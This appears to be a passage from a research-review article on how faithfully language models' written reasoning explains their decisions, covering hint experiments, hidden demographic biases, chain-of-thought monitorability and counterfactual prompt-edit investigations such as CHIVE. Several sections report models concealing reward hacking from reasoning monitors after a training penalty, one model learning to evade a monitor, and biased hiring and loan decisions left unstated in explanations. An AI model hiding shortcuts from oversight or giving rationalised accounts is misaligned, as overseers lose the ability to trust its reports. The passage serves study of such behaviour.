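| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
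| Tags in the prompt give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An illicitly obtained answer key gives this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor cue. The keyword search counted any mention of an expert's opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. Many models probably mentioned the professor and then argued as if the opinion had made no difference. A reader would learn from that reasoning that the cue was present, but not that it had decided the answer.

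The wording of the hints also affects how often models acknowledge them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of Young's hints, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks this is partly because the new hints were more explicit. These percentages are therefore useful for comparing models within one experiment, but they don't measure how honest a model is in general.

Some answers may also have changed by chance. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to position (A), still produced 186 changes. If 186 of the 650 changes in the table's first row were unrelated to the hint, the models could have acknowledged the hint in about half of the remaining cases instead of 35.5%.

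In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the final answers may omit it simply because they are short summaries. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

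Models acknowledge hints more often when asked about them directly. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned sycophantic hints, which invite a model to please the user, 43.6% of the time, but the models confirmed seeing these hints 89.1% of the time when asked. However, a model can detect a hint in the prompt without being able to report whether it affected the answer. The models confirmed seeing 90.9% of the hints in metadata but followed only 15.5%.

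### Race, gender and religion in decisions about people

A hint that gives away an answer is an artificial cue. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a more realistic task, deciding which job applicants to interview. They gave models résumés that differed only in the race (Black or White) or gender suggested by the candidate's name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

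With simple prompts, the interview rates hardly differed. But when the researchers added a real company's description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found the same preferences across 29 models, along with a penalty for disabled candidates.

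Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o read them, but found no mention of either. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name changed the decision, and again the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A few of those decisions might have changed by chance, but chance probably doesn't explain the overall difference.

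The researchers also tested what caused the differences in interview rates by editing the internal activations of four open models. Like P-ClArC, the method for correcting image classifiers, their edit gives every input the same value along one direction. This direction separates the two groups of candidates, and the value is the midpoint between them. The edit reduced the differences to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1.

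The same edit also worked without names, when the only cue to race was a college affiliation, such as Morehouse College instead of Emory University. The researchers had estimated the directions from unrelated scenarios, so this is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the college's prestige.

Karvonen and Marks knew which cues to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for cues that influence a decision but don't appear in the reasoning. They studied seven models on hiring, loan applications and university admissions. Their method has four steps:

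1. A language model reads 30 applications from each dataset and suggests cues that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of many applications, one that strengthens the cue and one that weakens or removes it.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, and a statistical test checks whether the decisions change more often in one direction than in the other.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning for the changed decisions. The method discards the cue if more than 30% of these responses cite it as a reason.

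The effect is the difference between the two acceptance rates. Suppose a model accepts 80 of 1,000 applications only with the cue and another 40 only without it. The effect is then (80 − 40)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. The other 880 applications get the same decision either way, so they don't affect the difference.

In one example, a sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The applicant's debts and income were the same in both versions, but the model treated the debt as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

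The table gives the largest unmentioned effect for several cues.

| Task | Favoured feature | Model | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female candidate | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidate | QwQ-32B | 5.1 |
| Hiring | Knowledge of Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Loans | Proficiency in English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
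| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | QwQ-32B | 6.0 |
| Admissions | Name that doesn't sound White | Gemma 3 12B | 5.8 |

Because these are the largest effects, chance has probably inflated some of them. A third of all the effects Arcuschin and colleagues reported had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The edits may also have changed more than the intended cue, although an automatic check removed 42% of the proposed cues for this reason. The results for race and gender are the most convincing, because they went in the same direction in all three tasks and agree with those of Karvonen and Marks.

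Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method on planted cues. They instructed a model to favour certain applicants and either hide this in its reasoning or state it. The method detected 85% of the hidden preferences and correctly discarded all the stated ones. Like other automated searches, the method can't find a cue that the language model doesn't propose.

Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, mentioned demographic features most often. One race-related cue appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But some of these mentions were denials, such as loan decisions in which the response noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The method can count such a denial as a mention, so it may discard a cue that changed the decision.

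### An accidental penalty on reasoning

If a model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut, a developer might be tempted to penalise the mention during training. Google did something like this by accident while penalising *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the penalty also affected the model's reasoning.

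According to the report's figures, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run.

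Suppose an honest solution earns 0.6 points on average, a hack earns 1 point, and the model loses 0.5 points if it mentions the hack. A hack it mentions then earns 0.5 points, less than an honest solution, but a hack it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training favours whatever earns the most, so it favours hacking without mentioning it, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

The penalty also makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. If half of a model's solutions are hacks, honest solutions never mention hacking, and 11.2% of hacks go unmentioned, then a solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking has about a 10% chance of being a hack. If 36.4% of hacks go unmentioned, the chance is about 27%. Counting only mentions of hacking would make this change look like an improvement.

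Even without intervention, a model's reasoning may not mention a shortcut. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Newer models may be harder to monitor for other reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase their control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it did not exist yet.

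### When a model's own account is informative

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a large network, so an explanation may leave out a hint and still accurately describe other steps that mattered.

They tested whether reasoning that didn't mention a hint could still carry its influence. For each question, they compared two effects on the probability p of the hinted answer:

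- Direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)
- Indirect effect = p(question without hint, reasoning written with hint) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 without the hint. When the model is given the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint, but not the hint itself, the probability rises to 0.40. The indirect effect is the difference, 0.30, so the reasoning influenced the answer rather than only justifying it afterward. For hints from a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects in all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions.

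This is good evidence that the reasoning often helped produce the answer. But someone looking for a shortcut needs to know about the hint, and they are as likely to miss it if the explanation is incomplete as if it is false.

Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generated n explanations for the same question, of which c mentioned the hint, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one that did:

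faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

When Google's Gemma 3 4B gave 16 explanations per question, at least one mentioned the professor for close to 90% of the questions. A model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its explanations would reach about the same rate, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. Reading several explanations can therefore uncover a cue that a single one leaves out, though this hardly helped with the small models when the hints were in metadata or visual marks.

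The kind of task probably matters too. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful when a model can't solve a problem without working through it. A model can judge a résumé without working through it step by step, and it can easily find plausible reasons to accept or reject a candidate. The kind of cue can also matter a lot. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

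Training can make a model's reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward reasoning for its *mutual information* with the output, which is how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. Because no monitor judges whether the reasoning looks acceptable, the model has less incentive to hide a shortcut. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses by models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

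A model's stated reasoning can predict its answer without revealing what caused that answer. If a model always writes "lacks relevant experience" before rejecting a candidate, the phrase predicts the rejection even when the candidate's name decided it.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models on the measured results of interventions. In one task, they delete part of a prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B, and record whether the model's answer changes. They then train a copy of the model to predict whether the answer changes and, if so, what the new answer is. Unlike the penalty in Google's run, this training rewards explanations that match what the model does.

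In another task, the copy describes which inputs activate a particular feature inside the original model, Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 for similarity to reference descriptions. A trained copy scored 76.2, compared with 70.3 for the similarly sized Qwen3-8B and at most 74.1 for a much larger Llama model. An untrained copy scored 40.1, even when the researchers counted only the best of five attempts. Li and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own workings but need training to describe them well. The closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as the trained copy, so a model doesn't have to be identical to the one it explains.

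They also found an advantage for self-explanation when models predicted the effects of deleting part of a prompt. Such a model could tell a recruiter whether removing an applicant's name would change the decision, but only if the recruiter thought to ask about the name. The answer would be only a prediction, which the recruiter could check by removing the name and rerunning the original model.

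## Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated checks like the one in which a recruiter removes an applicant's name and reruns the model. They judged an explanation by how well it helps someone predict how the model would respond to a different prompt. For example, if a model misreads a program because of a variable's name, renaming the variable should prevent the mistake.

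A text classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input, so one minimal edit can show that a word mattered. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so its answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) also argues that counterfactual explanations for classifiers don't transfer directly to prompts. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compare how often a behaviour occurs before and after an edit.

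Their procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), uses language models at every step:

1. The model under study answers a prompt 30 times. An investigator, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, looks for something unexpected in at least 30% of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and another model applies the question to each response.
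2. The investigator proposes possible causes.
3. It edits the prompt to remove or change one suspected cause.
4. The model under study answers the edited prompt 30 times.
5. The same question gives the new rate. A large change supports the proposed cause, and little or no change counts against it.

The investigator runs about 10 to 15 such experiments and writes a report. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

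### The mistake about randomNum

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. Math.random() gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. randomNum(10, 2) multiplies that number by 10, rounds the product down to a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma traced these steps correctly, but in 26 of 30 responses it then gave a range that ended at or near max, such as 2 to 9.

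| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 43% |
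| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | 73% |

Opus concluded from the renamings that "max" and "min" together cause the mistake, and that other names cause it to the extent that they suggest limits. Renaming the parameters everywhere leaves the function's behaviour unchanged, so these edits are a fairly clean test of the names' effect. The mistake rate was 3% with neutral names. Keeping only "min" added 14 percentage points, and keeping only "max" added 4. If these effects were additive, both names together would give 21%, but the actual rate was 87%. About 66 points therefore depend on the combination, though "offset" may hint at the correct reading and make "max" look less harmful than it is.

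Opus also listed three hypotheses as refuted. The first was that the surrounding script confused Gemma. A clear test counted against this, because the mistake was just as common without the script. The second was that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug in order to be helpful. Opus rejected this because 43% of the responses still contained the mistake when the user asked for bugs. But that edit halved the error rate, which chance can't plausibly explain. The second hypothesis remains open, because asking for bugs might have removed a reluctance to mention them, or it might have made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully.

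The third hypothesis was that a comment explaining the parameters would override their names. With the comment added, the mistake still appeared in 22 of 30 responses, compared with 26 before. The comment clearly didn't solve the problem, but the sample is too small to tell whether it helped a little.

The yes-or-no question weakens several of these results because it counts a response as free of the mistake even if Gemma gives no range at all. It therefore can't establish the claim in Opus's report that Gemma identified the range correctly about 97% of the time with the names a and b. Gemma may sometimes have avoided the mistake only because "between b and a" is not a natural summary. Someone would have to read the responses to find out.

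### How many responses a comparison needs

Select Statistics, a statistics consultancy, gives a standard formula for the number of responses n needed from each version of a prompt:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. To distinguish 87% from 60%:

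n = 7.84 · (0.1131 + 0.2400) / 0.0729 ≈ 38

That makes 76 responses in all. With CHIVE's 30 responses per prompt, the chance of detecting this difference is about 70%. It is about 30% with the 10 responses per prompt that Karvonen and colleagues used to generate training data with less compute. It would take about 125 responses per prompt to distinguish 87% from 73%, the rate with the explanatory comment, but only a handful to distinguish 87% from 3%.

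Karvonen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty when they turn experiments into test questions. Each question is a claim that a certain edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. The request for bugs, with a change of about 43 points, is therefore left out.

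### Predicting the effect of an edit

Most of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. From 4,714 prompts, Karvonen and colleagues obtained 1,408 investigations of Gemma and 4,433 claims. They removed claims with vague causes, edits that another model couldn't reproduce from a description, and edits that changed several things at once. They also balanced true and false claims, which left 1,294 claims.

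They used these claims to test whether *interpretability tools*, which help people study a model's internal workings, make the model's behaviour easier to predict. Each predictor was a language model that read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools that put Gemma's internal activations into words. A *sparse autoencoder* splits an activation into features with short labels, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes it in free text, and an *activation oracle* answers questions about it. The table gives each predictor's AUC for telling true claims from false ones.

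| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and for Gemma's claims without the filters.

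The tools did sometimes provide useful information. For randomNum, Karvonen and colleagues report that the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the names. But in another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, and the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led the predictor to conclude wrongly that changing the default would make no difference, although it had been right without the autoencoder.

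The descriptions usually mentioned the suspected cause and the behaviour, both of which were already visible in the conversation. They explicitly connected the two for only 3 of the 479 true claims examined.

Editing the prompt is a fair test of whether the tools reveal causes that an edit can check, but anyone who can run the model can make the edit without the tools. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* includes one author's expectation that the tools will be more useful where no realistic edit exists. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test, and it is hard to write a convincing scenario that doesn't raise that suspicion. The study doesn't test such cases.

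### Training models on the investigations

Karvonen and colleagues also used the investigations to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. One version of each model learned to predict whether an edit would change its behaviour. Another learned to answer "why did you do that?" with a full investigation report, including causes, edits and rates. Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so its progress can't come from copying a stronger model.

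Learning to predict edits worked better. On new investigations, both models scored within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the models on moral dilemmas in which the user had stated an opinion, a kind of hint the training had not targeted. The table shows how often each model attributed its answer to the user's opinion, depending on whether removing the opinion changed the answer.

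| Model | Prediction: opinion mattered | Prediction: it did not | Explanation: opinion mattered | Explanation: it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 61% | 31% |

Training on reports taught Qwen3-8B to cite the opinion as a cause, but it did so almost equally often whether or not the opinion had mattered. The larger model did better. Its explanations were right 68% of the time across these dilemmas and a set of exam questions with hints, up from 59% before training.

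On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently proposed specific edits that often would not have worked. A model that answers as if reporting an experiment may therefore seem more trustworthy than it is, since it hasn't run one.

The study found no sign that models have special knowledge of their own behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which used CHIVE's method for part of its training data, reached a different result. It trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. In tests for problems such as lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907, while two larger models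 trained on the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647.

That is a large gap, but the comparison covers only one model's behaviour, and the larger models may have learned poorly for other reasons. The two studies also tested different tasks, one detecting a lie the model had already told and the other predicting the effect of an edit.

### What prompt edits add to token deletion

PromptExp masks one token at a time, which would work badly on randomNum because each parameter name appears twice in the function, and masking one occurrence breaks the code. A person or an investigator model can rename both occurrences, or test an idea that no single token represents. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, it chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show listed, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. After the investigator moved the show to the end of the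 list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30.

Each edit needs many responses, but a few well-chosen edits can still require fewer responses than a complete search. Testing the original randomNum prompt and nine edits to it took 300 responses. If the prompt had 500 tokens, estimating a rate for every masked token would take 15,000. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

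One advantage of a complete search is that nobody needs to think of the cause first. Karvonen and colleagues expect this to matter little with strong investigators. They described four odd behaviours to two older Opus models and asked them to guess the causes, which an earlier study had found with an interpretability tool. For each behaviour, the first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60% of attempts. However, four published examples are a small and possibly easy sample, and the results can't show how often an investigator misses a cause that nobody has found.

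An edit may also change more than the suspected cause. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping a patient's gender changed a model's answer to 14.9% of medical questions, but rephrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. The first figure alone is therefore weak evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. Repeated sampling is not a sufficient control, because it measures only the models' random variation. In another medical dataset, 14 of 24 effects exceeded that variation, but 12 of those 14 were not distinguishable from the effects of paraphrasing.

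CHIVE does not include matched paraphrases. It gets some protection from requiring a 50-point change and from checking that another model can reproduce the effect from a description of the edit. The unsuccessful edits in the randomNum case also help, because removing the rest of the script changed far more text than renaming two parameters, but the mistake remained. Matched paraphrases would be needed to test a smaller effect.

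Counting changed answers can also miss a real influence. When Yang and colleagues changed men to women in professional biographies, Qwen3-32B consistently shifted towards "nurse" and away from "professor". The shift was so small that it changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

### Whether the cause is a fault

The renamings are good evidence that the names caused most of Gemma's mistakes, but they don't show how much Gemma should rely on names, which depends on the question. Gemma relied on them too much if the user wants to know what the script does, because the correct range is 2 to 11. But a user who asks what the programmer intended might prefer Gemma's answer, since a person who calls two parameters max and min probably wants numbers between them. In that case the script has a bug, and a good response would mention both ranges.

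Names usually describe what code does, so they aren't strictly a spurious cue. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked older models to choose the correct description of a piece of code from two options. GPT-4o-mini was right 99.0% of the time, whether the code had its original names or neutral placeholders such as "var0". When the researchers instead used names from the code that the wrong option described, its accuracy fell to 76.1%. Names help human programmers too, and Shen and colleagues object only to models giving names too much weight when the code contradicts them.

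Sometimes the confirmed cause is an instruction. In another CHIVE investigation, a model invented a file name because the developer's standing instructions required it to respond with "NO other text". When the investigator removed that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The developer still has to decide whether the model should have broken the rule or the rule should have allowed for missing files.
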